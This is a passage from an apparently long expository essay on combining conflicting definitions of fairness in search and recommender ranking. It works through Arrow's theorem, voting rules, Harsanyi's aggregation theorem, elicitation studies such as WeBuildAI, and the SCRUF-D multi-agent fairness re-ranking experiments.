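A group can avoid the dilemma by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, but the operator would then re-rank the page against the wishes of two of the three users. The group must also agree first on which statements are the premises. Someone who is sure that the page is fine may start from that conclusion and decide that such gaps need no correction.

A group can also authorize a person or panel to resolve contradictions, much as an expert standard would. Or it can accept a statement only if more than a certain share of people support it. For three linked statements like these, a threshold of two-thirds is enough to prevent contradictions. No statement in the example has more than two-thirds support, so the group would reach no view and the page would stay as it is.

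### When users disagree along one line

These theorems are about rules that must work for any combination of views, but real disagreements may be more orderly. Suppose users care only about local outlets' share of exposure on the hospital page, and each user likes a share less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In 1948, Duncan Black showed that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking. The favorite of the median, or middle, voter ranks first.

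The three users' favorite shares are 50%, 33.3% and 25%, so the median is 33.3%. It beats 50% with the votes of the count and relevance users, and 25% with the votes of the count and equal-shares users. It would also beat shares that nobody has proposed, such as 40% or 30%. The order of voting no longer matters, because the median share wins no matter when it is put to a vote.

If the operator asks users for their favorite share and adopts the median, users have no reason to lie. The equal-shares user could claim to want 90%, but the median would still be 33.3%. This user could change the result only by naming a figure below 33.3%, which would move it away from the share they want. With an even number of users, there may be no single middle voter, but the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that adding an imaginary "phantom" voter with fixed preferences can solve this.

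In the original example, however, the relevance user ranks count last, even though count gives local outlets the middle share. That ranking creates the cycle, because count would have beaten both other criteria if this user had ranked it second. The relevance user must care about something besides the local share, such as whether a criterion rewards outlets for publishing more.

Reordering the criteria along the line cannot fix this. Morreau (2025) invites readers to check this in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. With three options, preferences are single-peaked only if nobody ranks the middle option last. In the cycle, each criterion is somebody's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

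The median can also match different criteria on different pages. Suppose another search returns four local articles with a total relevance of 2.0 and two national ones with a total of 1.5. Equal shares would still give the local outlets 50%, while relevance would give them 57.1% and article count would give them 66.7%. The median is now the share that the relevance user prefers. Users could settle on a share for every page this way without agreeing on a criterion.

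Black's result also does not extend to disagreements about several things at once, such as the local share, the range of political views and the usefulness of the page, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. They offer a partial substitute, a rule that a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win. Under certain conditions, no option can then beat the average voter's favorite. These conditions do not always hold. In the cycle over the three criteria, each winner has two votes out of three, or 66.7%, so a 64% requirement would not break the cycle.

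### Other ways out

No voting rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, but a group that drops any one of them can meet the rest. *Salvaging Majority Rule*, a set of lecture notes by Starr and Kravitz (2009), gives an example for each of four conditions. If the group drops non-dictatorship, it can appoint a king. If it drops unanimity, it can write a fixed ranking into its constitution and ignore what voters want, which resembles a legal definition of fairness imposed on a search engine. If it restricts the preferences people may have, it can use majority voting. If it drops independence, it can use the Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in each voter's ranking.

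Suppose the Borda count gives a criterion 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. The three users in the cycle then give every criterion 3 points, so all three tie. With other rankings the Borda count finds a winner, but users' opinions of a third criterion can affect which of two others wins. Say three users rank the criteria count, equal shares, relevance, and two rank them equal shares, count, relevance. Count wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer equal shares move count to the bottom of their lists, count falls to 6 points and equal shares wins, although nobody has changed their order of those two criteria. When critics complained about tactics like this, Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly answered that he had intended his method for honest people.

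Independence may be too strict a condition. The political theorist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000. Under independence, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader could not affect the ranking of Gore and Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that groups using rankings must weaken independence if they want to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

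Many voting rules then become available, but they can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. The table replaces those options with the fairness criteria.

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | equal shares | count | relevance |
| 4 | equal shares | relevance | count |
| 9 | count | relevance | equal shares |
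| 4 | relevance | equal shares | count |
| 2 | relevance | count | equal shares |

Majorities again form a cycle. Equal shares beats count by 12 to 11, count beats relevance by 13 to 10, and relevance beats equal shares by 15 to 8. Three well-known rules each produce a different winner:

- Under the Borda count, relevance wins with 25 points, against 24 for count and 20 for equal shares.
- Under instant runoff, the criterion with the fewest first choices drops out. That is relevance, with 6, and equal shares then beats count by 12 to 11.
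- Under ranked pairs, the narrowest majority in the cycle does not count. That is the 12 to 11 vote for equal shares over count, so count wins.

Someone who already knew the rankings could therefore choose the winner by choosing the rule.

The operator could also ask users to grade each criterion, which gives more information than a ranking, and adopt the criterion with the highest median grade. The grades below are consistent with the rankings in the original cycle.

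| | Equal shares | Count | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-shares user | excellent | good | terrible |
| Count user | terrible | excellent | acceptable |
| Relevance user | acceptable | poor | excellent |
| Median grade | acceptable | good | acceptable |

Count now wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, with an odd number of users, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades instead of rankings. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover grading.

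Grading works only if users mean roughly the same thing by the same words. If the equal-shares user had called count "acceptable" instead of "good", all three criteria would have tied, though that user's ranking would not have changed. When people's standards may differ widely, grades give no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

Users could also rate how strongly they feel with numbers. The economist Amartya Sen showed that such numbers help only if they are comparable between people. If they are, an operator can add them up, and John Harsanyi's theorem gives one justification for doing so. But someone must first establish how one user's mild annoyance compares with another's strong objection.

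Finally, a rule could accept ties or name several acceptable criteria. If the 23 users could reject a criterion only when at least 64% of them preferred a rival, they would reject equal shares, since 65% prefer relevance to it, and keep both count and relevance. This avoids claiming an agreement that does not exist, but the system still needs one order for the page, so chance or the operator's judgment would have to choose between the two.

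A voting rule could relax Arrow's demand for consistent ties and keep his other conditions. Gibbard showed that any such rule creates an oligarchy, a group whose members can each block a collective preference. If the oligarchy includes every user, one criterion can rank above another only when nobody objects, so all three criteria in the cycle would tie.

### Imperfect rules and acceptable ones

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. A skeptic could similarly argue that users have no collective view of fairness for a search engine to follow. The case of the 23 users partly supports this argument. If an operator used the Borda count and announced that its users had chosen relevance, it would be hiding how much the result depended on the voting rule.

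A voting rule may still be acceptable despite Arrow's theorem, which shows only that each rule breaks at least one condition for at least one combination of rankings. That combination may never occur in practice. Arrow described his conditions as value judgments, so users can reasonably decide that one of them matters less than the others.

An operator can also limit this problem by using the collected rankings to find a criterion that beats each of the others in a pairwise vote. If there is one, the operator can adopt it, and otherwise it can use a backup rule announced before the vote. This procedure does not satisfy independence, but the backup rule matters only when there is no such winner, and the operator can't choose that rule to suit the result.

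Late in life, Black took a similarly relaxed view. In *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees* (Black, 1991), he argued that the best procedure selects the option that is highest "on average" on members' lists. Since there is more than one kind of average, he considered more than one procedure acceptable. Economists likewise report both mean and median incomes, and the difference between them does not make either figure meaningless.

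Some evidence also suggests that people can favor a rule despite its formal faults. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) compared two approaches to combining judgments on linked arguments. The first adopts the judgment with the most votes on each argument, which can make the collective view inconsistent. The second keeps the collective view consistent and never directly contradicts any member, but can leave the group undecided. Each approach meets some formal conditions that the other breaks. In randomized experiments, participants generally preferred the first approach, though not in every situation. However, they were judging sample votes and outcomes, and might be less tolerant of a rule that controlled their own news feed.

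The skeptic also has to say what the system should do instead. Rejecting every voting rule as imperfect would leave the existing criterion in place, as a veto would, and that criterion may never have won a vote under any rule.

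## Third view: the definitions can be weighted and added up

Arrow's theorem covers only rules based on rankings. Supporters of a third view would also ask users how strongly they feel about each definition, weight each answer, and add up the results.

### What strength of preference adds

Suppose the three users whose rankings formed a majority cycle now score each criterion, giving 10 to the best and 0 to the worst.

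| | Equal shares | Count | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-shares user | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Count user | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Relevance user | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 15 |

Adding up scores removes the cycle because totals always have a consistent order. The comparison between any two criteria depends only on the scores for those two, so adding also satisfies a version of Arrow's independence condition. It avoids Arrow's conclusion because scores contain information that rankings leave out.

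The scores need a definite meaning, and economists usually define them using lotteries. The equal-shares user's score of 8 for count means that this user is indifferent between getting count for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of equal shares and a 20% chance of relevance. Economists call these scores von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

*Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that a person's choices between lotteries do not fix the unit or zero point of these utilities. The relevance user's scores could all be doubled, to 20, 8 and 0, and still describe the same choices. But relevance would then win with 25 points, against 18 each for the other two criteria. These choices show how much a person cares about one option compared with another, but not whether that person cares more than someone else does.

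The operator could require everyone to use the same range, as in the table. That assumes all users care equally, which is doubtful if one has followed local news for years and another has barely thought about it. Adding an unpopular option can also change which criterion wins. Suppose someone adds paid placement, which gives outlets as much exposure as they buy. The count user finds it far worse than anything else on the list, so this user's other scores must move closer together, to 10 for count, 9 for relevance and 8 for equal shares. The other two users think it exactly as bad as their current last choices, so their scores stay the same. Equal shares now wins with 22 points, against 19 for relevance and 18 for count, although nobody has changed their mind about those three. Arrow's independence condition was meant to prevent this kind of effect.

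### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities instead of combining them in some other way. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person judges a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. It assumes that the group's overall judgment works the same way. It then adds one condition: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. From this it follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

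W = a + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where a is a constant. To guarantee positive weights, the theorem needs a stronger condition. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another and somebody finds it better, the group must prefer it.

Two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss, show why other formulas fail. In the first, the coin decides which of two users gets a utility of 10, while the other gets 0. In the second, both get 10 or both get 0. Each user has an even chance of getting 10 in either lottery and is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent as well. Adding the utilities gives this result, since the expected sum is 10 in both lotteries. Multiplying them gives 0 for the first lottery and an average of 50 for the second, and counting only the worse-off user gives 0 and 5, so the group would prefer the second lottery under either formula.

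According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later writers supplied correct ones. The result still holds approximately if the group breaks the conditions slightly. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that the group's utility then differs from some weighted sum by at most half the permitted violation.

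The theorem does not determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless units of utility can be compared across people. The paper suggests averaging people's choices instead, which needs no common unit. If each of the three users would always choose the page nearest their own criterion, a system with equal weights would show each page on a third of visits. The local outlets would average 36.1% of the exposure, but each user would see a page they consider unfair on two-thirds of visits.

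### Adding up metrics instead of people

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies Harsanyi's theorem to a single person who cares about several metrics at once. He imagines one evaluator for each metric, who cares about nothing else. If every one of these evaluators is indifferent between two lotteries over the metrics' values, he argues, the overall measure must be indifferent too. It must therefore have the form

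overall value = α + Σ w_M u_M(v_M).

Here v_M is the value of metric M, u_M measures how good that value is, w_M is the metric's weight, and α is a constant. Kinney deliberately leaves the choice of weights and utility functions to moral and political debate. He thinks only the adding should be beyond dispute.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have challenged the indifference condition, arguing that a group should care about how people fare once the uncertainty is over, and not only about their prospects beforehand. For example, the operator of the hospital page could toss a coin and permanently adopt either equal shares or relevance, or could adopt a compromise that both users value exactly halfway between the two. Each user is indifferent between the coin and the compromise, so the condition requires the operator to be indifferent as well. But the coin, unlike the compromise, is certain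 to leave one user with their worst result, which seems a good reason to prefer the compromise.

Kinney accepts that this objection is serious when the utilities stand for the well-being of actual people, because one person's gain does not make up for another's loss the way a good lunch can make up for a bad breakfast. But his evaluators are imaginary, so nobody is harmed when the one who cares only about a particular accuracy score does badly. He adds that if such people existed, we would think them "viciously myopic".

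He also notes that a different condition would not require a weighted sum. The economist John Weymark showed this in 1993 for the condition that the overall measure must prefer one lottery to another whenever every evaluator strictly prefers it. On the hospital page, suppose one evaluator values every point of local exposure above 25% and another values every point below 50%. Between 25% and 50%, one gains exactly what the other loses, so no lottery is better for both and the condition rules nothing out. The operator could then use a measure that peaks at 40%, even though no weighted sum of the two evaluators' utilities peaks there.

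Kinney's reply does not apply to an operator adding up the views of real users. The equal-shares user and the relevance user are separate people, and each would have to live with the result of the coin toss. A supporter of adding could answer that these users are judging what outlets deserve, so the loser suffers little more than annoyance at being overruled. That makes the objection less serious than it would be in medicine. But the same answer weakens the case for counting strength of feeling, because a user can hold a poorly reasoned view very strongly. The outlets also have more at stake than the users, since a local paper that lost the toss might have to close. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports a designer balancing several metrics better than an operator balancing several people.

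Even for a single designer, the result depends heavily on the utility functions. Kinney illustrates this with 7,212 predictions by COMPAS, the reoffending tool whose alleged bias set off the 2016 dispute over fairness metrics. He uses two measures of accuracy and one of fairness, which compares error rates for Black defendants and others. All three have a maximum of 0. COMPAS scored −0.459 and −0.740 on accuracy and −0.145 on fairness. Kinney first sets the utility of a score r at 1/|r|, which gives 2.18 and 1.35 for accuracy and 6.90 for fairness. COMPAS would then appeal most to someone who cared only about fairness, even though a well-known audit had found it unfair to Black defendants. When Kinney replaces the fairness utility with its logarithm, it drops to 1.93, and COMPAS appeals most to someone who cares only about the first accuracy measure.

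### Finding a compromise on the hospital page

On the hospital page, the three users want local outlets to get 25%, 33.3% and 50% of the exposure. Here too, the operator has to decide how each user's dissatisfaction grows as the share moves away from their target. If it grows in proportion to the distance, total dissatisfaction is lowest at the median target, 33.3%. If it grows with the square of the distance, the total is lowest at the average target, 36.1%. Squaring makes a miss of 20 points count four times as much as a miss of 10, so the equal-shares user, whose 50% target is furthest from the others, raises the result.

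A difference of 2.8 points is small, but the users have stated only their targets, so the operator would have to choose between the two figures by assumption. Users could also gain by exaggerating under the squared version. If the equal-shares user claimed to want 90%, the average would rise to 49.4%, very close to what this user really wants, while the median would not change.

The average gives the operator a single formula to publish in advance, whereas the median can match different criteria on different pages. The formula adds together one third of the local share that each criterion recommends. On the earlier page with four local articles, where the targets were 50%, 57.1% and 66.7%, local outlets would get 57.9%.

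Adding is not the only way to combine utilities. Shah and Micha (2024), in *Fairness in AI/ML via Social Choice*, compare three rules:

- the sum, which maximizes total or average utility;
- the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's utilities together;
- the worst-off rule, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible.

In one example, two people value only one option, a third values only another, and a system can divide its choices between the two. If the options are pages, a system that maximizes the sum of the three people's values always shows the page that two of them like. A system that follows the worst-off rule shows each page half the time. A system that maximizes the Nash product shows the majority's page two-thirds of the time, which matches the share of people who want it.

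Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, make a similar case for the product. They study problems in which several parties with different goals must share one solution, and show that an average score can look good even when one party has sacrificed far more than the others. A product penalizes this because one very low factor lowers the whole result. Their method builds on John Nash's model of bargaining, which multiplies together the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

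The table applies these rules to the hospital page. It measures dissatisfaction by plain distance unless it says otherwise.

| Rule | Best local share |
|---|---|
| Sum | 33.3% |
| Sum, with squared distance | 36.1% |
| Nash product, if a share 25 points from a user's target is worth nothing to them | 34.4% |
| Nash product, if the fallback is the page sorted by relevance alone | 25.8% |
| Worst-off rule | 37.5% |

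The Nash product avoids part of the problem of comparing people. Doubling one user's utilities doubles the product for every share, so the best share stays the same. But the product needs a zero point, and the choice strongly affects the result. If the zero point is the page sorted by relevance, users get that page when they can't agree. It gives local outlets 22.5%, only 2.5 points below the relevance user's target. This user loses little without an agreement and would reject any share above 27.5%, so the share that maximizes the product is close to their target. A company that made its existing ranking the fallback would therefore favor users who already liked that ranking.

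The worst-off rule gives 37.5% because that share is equally far from 25% and 50%. Squaring the distances would not change the result, but the rule treats a miss of 12.5 points as equally bad for both users. The count user has no effect on the result, but a single new user who wanted 90% would raise it to 57.5%.

### Learning what users want

All these calculations start from targets and utilities, which few users could state. Researchers therefore often show people two options, ask which is better or fairer, and infer the weights from many such answers.

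Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with about 18 million comparisons that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They described each outcome by features such as the number and ages of the victims. Their method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature, combines the individual models into one summary, and uses it to predict how everyone would vote on a new dilemma.

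Under these assumptions, most of the common voting rules produce the same winner, the option with the highest typical utility in the summary. This does not solve the problem of the 23 users, where three rules produced three winners, because the summary treats differences between people as random variation around a shared set of values. That removes the kind of disagreement that made the rules conflict.

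Noothigattu and colleagues also warn against using choice probabilities to measure how strongly people prefer an option. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean treating the young patient is worth nine times as much. Similarly, nine out of ten readers might prefer one page to another but hardly care which they see.

### Letting models of people vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) took a small community through the whole process, working for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations that feed people. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organizations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places might make the distribution fairer but could mean longer drives for volunteers.

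The researchers recruited staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, and built 23 individual models. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty, the number of clients and the date of the last donation. Each answered 40 to 50 questions in the first session, and software estimated how much weight they gave each feature. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules. When they later compared these rules with the models learned from their answers, ten preferred the models and five preferred the rules.

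For each donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda count. All but one participant wanted some groups to have more influence than others. On average they gave the nonprofit's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The system then shows a staff member the top twelve recipients with an explanation, and that person makes the final choice.

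Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index was 68 for the staff's decisions, 42 for the system's and 32 for a random choice. The system also sent more food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% under the staff's choices. The median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

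These results show that people without technical training can shape a working rule, but they are weaker evidence that voting was the reason it did well. The staff were busy and often chose recipients for convenience, so a simple formula written by one thoughtful person might also have beaten them. The participants also all favored poorer areas and areas with less access to fresh food, and differed mainly over how much each factor should count. The users of the hospital page, by contrast, disagree about what the page should achieve.

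The way the researchers asked the questions also affected the answers. One staff member concentrated on travel time when comparing pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work, but gave more weight to poverty and income when writing general rules. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more practical. Similarly, a reader might support equal shares in principle but keep choosing pages sorted by relevance, and the operator would have to decide which answer to count.

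Most participants said that taking part made the system seem fairer. One volunteer still called the algorithm fair but trusted the organization less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most.

### Panels that compare cases

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask about fairness more directly by showing each member of a panel two people whom an algorithm will judge. The member can say that both must get the same treatment, that one must do at least as well as the other, or that there is no constraint. Panel members don't have to choose between technical definitions, and their answers need not fit any simple formula.

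The algorithm then searches for the most accurate predictions that keep the total violation of these demands below a limit. Each violation counts in proportion to the share of the panel that made the demand. Suppose 60% of a panel said that two articles in a news feed deserved equal treatment, but the feed showed one on 80% of visits and the other on 50%. With a tolerance of 10 points, the 30-point gap is 20 points too large, and 60% of that adds 12 to the total. This is again a weighted sum, and it lets a system override a minority's demand whenever other demands use up the limit.

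Jung and colleagues collected judgments from 43 people about pairs of defendants in the COMPAS data. Participants' views of fairness varied greatly, as did how much those views conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of the conflict came from a small fraction of the demands, so a system could often meet the rest with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers analyzed each person's demands separately, so they did not test how well the weighted combination works for a divided panel. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) similarly used interviews and comparisons. Its participants slightly preferred equal error rates across groups but did not agree unanimously about individual cases.

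### When averaging silences a minority

Newer work builds on these studies. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI systems assembled from many contributors' models could make decisions by a Borda vote like that of Lee and colleagues, but it does not build such a system. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) turns the Moral Machine answers into 137 voters, one for each country with enough data, and calculates how much each would like various policies.

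*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of averaging. It studies rules that score each item by a weighted sum of its features, and asks how to combine different people's weights into one set. The usual method is to average them. Building on work by Feffer and colleagues (2023), the paper shows that averaging can leave a minority with no influence on the ranking. Suppose 60% of users want to favor local articles and 40% want to favor national ones just as strongly. The averaged weights still favor local articles, though less strongly. Because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, it matches the majority's preference on every pair of articles.

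Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. It treats each person's weights as a direction in space and finds the direction with the smallest total squared angle to all of them, counting each group by its size. They prove that if the items' features vary evenly in all directions, a group that makes up a given share of users will agree with the resulting order on at least that share of pairs, on average over many rankings. In the example, the angular mean is 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's, so the majority agrees with the resulting order on 60% of pairs and the minority on 40%.

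In a case this extreme, however, a direction 72 degrees away from "favor local articles" gives about three times as much weight to some other feature, such as an article's length, which neither group asked the system to consider. Each group gets its share of agreement partly because a ranking based on length will often match its wishes by chance. The guarantee covers how often the ranking matches a group's wishes, but not whether it does so for reasons the group would recognize.

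The choice of method made almost no difference on the original data from the Moral Machine, the food nonprofit and a study of kidney donation, because people's weights were similar. It mattered more when the data were reduced to the two features that divided people most. On the reduced kidney data, averaging gave the worst-served person 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement, and the angular mean gave them 3.3 times. On the reduced Moral Machine data, the figures were 0.4 and 1.9. A method that reduces a voter's influence each time it ranks an item that voter likes did better still, at 76 times the proportional share on the kidney data and 30 times on the Moral Machine data. It did better because it can adjust to each new set of items instead of applying one fixed formula.

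## Fourth view: keep several definitions and let them vote on each ranking

The computer scientists Robin Burke, Nicholas Mattei and their colleagues argue that a system can keep several definitions of fairness instead of averaging them into one formula for every page. Each time a user asks for a list, the definitions and the recommender vote on the order. If a list scores poorly on one definition, that definition gets more influence over later lists.

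Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of the idea in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*. One of their examples is a news recommender that should show readers articles from every part of their region over time and a range of perspectives in each day's headlines. The first aim applies to an average over weeks and the second to every page, so they need different measurements. Both aims can be met together, because an article from a neglected district may also offer a neglected perspective.

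Definitions can also differ in the reasons behind them. Aird and colleagues borrow four such reasons from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group may deserve a share because an outside rule such as a law requires it, because it has suffered a disadvantage, because it has performed well, or because it can make the best use of the share. These reasons often conflict, as in arguments about college admissions.

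### From a lottery to a vote

The first version was SCRUF (Social Choice for Re-ranking Under Fairness), which Sonboli, Burke and colleagues presented in *And the Winner Is…* (2020). They objected to the usual practice of building one fairness constraint into a model's training, because it hides a political choice inside an optimization problem. Instead, they gave each sensitive feature, such as a borrower's country, its own re-ranker, a program that moves items from neglected groups up the list. A lottery then chose one re-ranker for each user.

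One study compared four ways of choosing a re-ranker. The first gave every re-ranker an equal chance, and the second always picked the one whose groups had the worst recent record. The third made the chances proportional to how bad each record was. The fourth also considered the user's tastes, so that someone who had lent to many countries was more likely to get the re-ranker for countries. Always picking the worst record can leave the system repeatedly choosing the re-ranker for a group whose items the recommender rarely finds.

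The tests used film ratings and loans from Kiva, a nonprofit site where people lend small sums to borrowers, mostly in developing countries. The researchers measured accuracy with nDCG, a score that is higher when the items a user really chose appear nearer the top. On the film data, the share of recommendations from neglected groups rose from 3.9% to between 17.0% and 17.9%, and accuracy fell by about a quarter. On Kiva the share rose from 21.4% to about 32%, and accuracy fell by 16% to 25%. (The text of the paper gives the smallest loss as 5.5%, but its table implies 16%.)

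The equal-chance lottery did about as well on average as the more elaborate methods. The lottery that considered users' tastes was steadier, and on Kiva the variance of its fairness score over time was about a tenth as large.

*Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Burke, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single lottery with two stages. The first decides which definitions take part, and the second combines their preferences with the recommender's. The 2023 system SCRUF-D develops this design.

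### What a fairness agent does

SCRUF-D turns each definition into a fairness agent. As *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations* (2026) points out, the word does not refer here to a language model that carries out tasks. A fairness agent is a piece of software with three functions:

- evaluation, m, which looks at recent lists and returns a number from 0 (totally unfair by this definition) to 1 (fully fair);
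- compatibility, c, which looks at the user's history and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how good an opportunity this user offers;
- preference, which scores each item by how much it would help.

Agents can measure fairness in different ways. In the paper's Kiva example, the health agent compares the proportion of health loans in recent recommendations with their proportion in the catalog. The Africa agent checks whether every list includes at least one loan to an African country. The gender agent favors women or men, whichever group is underrepresented in recent lists.

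Systems usually calculate compatibility from entropy, a measure of how varied a user's past choices are. If p is the share of a reader's clicks that went to each type of outlet, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 1 for a reader who split their clicks evenly between local and national outlets, and 0 for one who read only national outlets. When a reader's choices are varied, the system guesses that they will tolerate a changed list, without asking them.

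### One request, step by step

When a user arrives, the recommender ranks items by how well they match that user's interests. The system then assigns agents to the request. Aird and colleagues test three assignment rules, two of which multiply unfairness (1 − m) by compatibility (c).

Suppose a news feed has one agent for local outlets and one for political range. The local agent's evaluation is 0.5 and the range agent's is 0.8, so local outlets have done worse lately. This reader's compatibility is 0.4 with the local agent and 0.8 with the range agent. Multiplying each agent's shortfall from a perfect evaluation of 1 by its compatibility gives 0.20 for the local agent and 0.16 for the range agent. Under the Lottery rule, the local agent has a 56% chance of acting alone and the range agent has a 44% chance. Under the Weighted rule, both act, with 56% and 44% of the agents' total weight. Under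 the Least Fair rule, the local agent acts alone because it has the lower evaluation, whatever the reader's tastes.

The chosen agents score or rank the items, and a voting rule combines their scores or rankings with the recommender's. The recommender always takes part, and the operator sets its weight. In the Kiva example, the lottery has picked only the health agent for a lender who will see three of six loans. The recommender has a weight of 0.75 and the health agent has 0.25.

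| Loan | Recommender's score | Health agent's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Central America | 0.3 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Clothing, Middle East (first) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Clothing, Central America | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Health, Africa | 0.0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Clothing, Middle East (second) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Agriculture, Africa | 0.0 | 0 | 0.000 |

The health loan to Central America moves from joint third to first. The system adds the finished list to its history, and every agent evaluates that history again before the next lender arrives. The health agent's evaluation is now 1, while the Africa agent's has dropped to 0.25 because the list included no African loans. The system therefore assigns the Africa agent to a second lender with the same tastes, and that agent puts an African loan in third place. When a third lender arrives, every evaluation is 1, so no agent acts and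 the recommender's list is unchanged.

### Four ways to combine the orders

Aird and colleagues test four voting rules. Rescoring adds a fixed bonus, scaled by the agent's weight, to the recommender's score for every item an agent favors. The Borda count uses only items' positions, not their scores. Copeland compares items in pairs and ranks them by number of wins. Ranked Pairs also compares items in pairs, but accepts the results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle.

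These rules can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose five equally weighted ballots rank three articles. Three ballots rank them a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a.

| Article | Borda points | Pairwise contests won |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2 |
| b | 7 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 0 |

Borda picks b, which no ballot ranks last. Copeland and Ranked Pairs pick a, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. A rule that adds up scores could pick either a or b. Suppose the three ballots that rank a first give a 1 point and c 0, and the two that rank b first give b 1 point and a 0. Then b wins if each of the first three ballots gives it more than a third of a point.

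SCRUF-D weights its ballots, so under the pairwise rules a small change in the weights can take an agent from complete control to none. Suppose the recommender has a weight of 0.6. A single agent with a weight of 1 wins every contest in which it has a preference. If two agents share that weight equally, each has 0.5, and the recommender wins any contest in which either agent is indifferent. Rescoring and Borda add up points, so an agent with little weight still has some effect.

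### What the experiments found

Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, ran the first comparison of the four rules, using two agents whose evaluations covered the last 100 users. On Kiva data, rescoring kept the most accuracy and gained the least fairness, followed by Borda, Ranked Pairs and Copeland, in that order. On synthetic data, Ranked Pairs was at the accurate end of the order, partly because it broke ties at random, whereas Copeland counted them as half a win. When the system combined the Weighted rule with pairwise voting, the recommender often outvoted both agents. The Least Fair rule sometimes kept choosing the agent whose target was harder to reach, leaving the other with too few turns.

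The longer paper adds films. Its data cover 3,900 films and 6,040 users, with one agent for non-English films and one for films with female writers and directors. The targets were 28% and 12% of recommendations, which match those films' shares of the catalog. To summarize the two agents' results, Aird and colleagues use

L½ = ¼(√m₁ + √m₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of each target that the system reached over the whole experiment. L½ equals the average if the two shares are the same and is lower if they differ. For each combination of rules, the researchers looked for the highest L½ that cost no more than 5% of accuracy. The table shows the results for the Weighted rule.

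| Method | Accuracy (nDCG) | Non-English films, share of target | Films by women, share of target | L½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.0331 | 51% | 11% | 0.274 |
| Rescoring | 0.0318 | 124% | 35% | 0.730 |
| Borda | 0.0318 | 105% | 36% | 0.660 |
| Copeland | 0.0315 | 101% | 39% | 0.665 |
| Ranked Pairs | 0.0316 | 119% | 39% | 0.737 |

Accuracy fell by 4% to 5%, and both groups gained a lot. Rescoring with the Lottery rule reduced accuracy by only 1%, with an L½ of 0.643. But the gains were uneven. Under rescoring, non-English films exceeded their target by almost a quarter, while films by women rose from about 1.3% of recommendations to 4.3%, still far below their 12% target. Multi-FR, an existing method, exceeded both targets, but its accuracy was only 0.0076.

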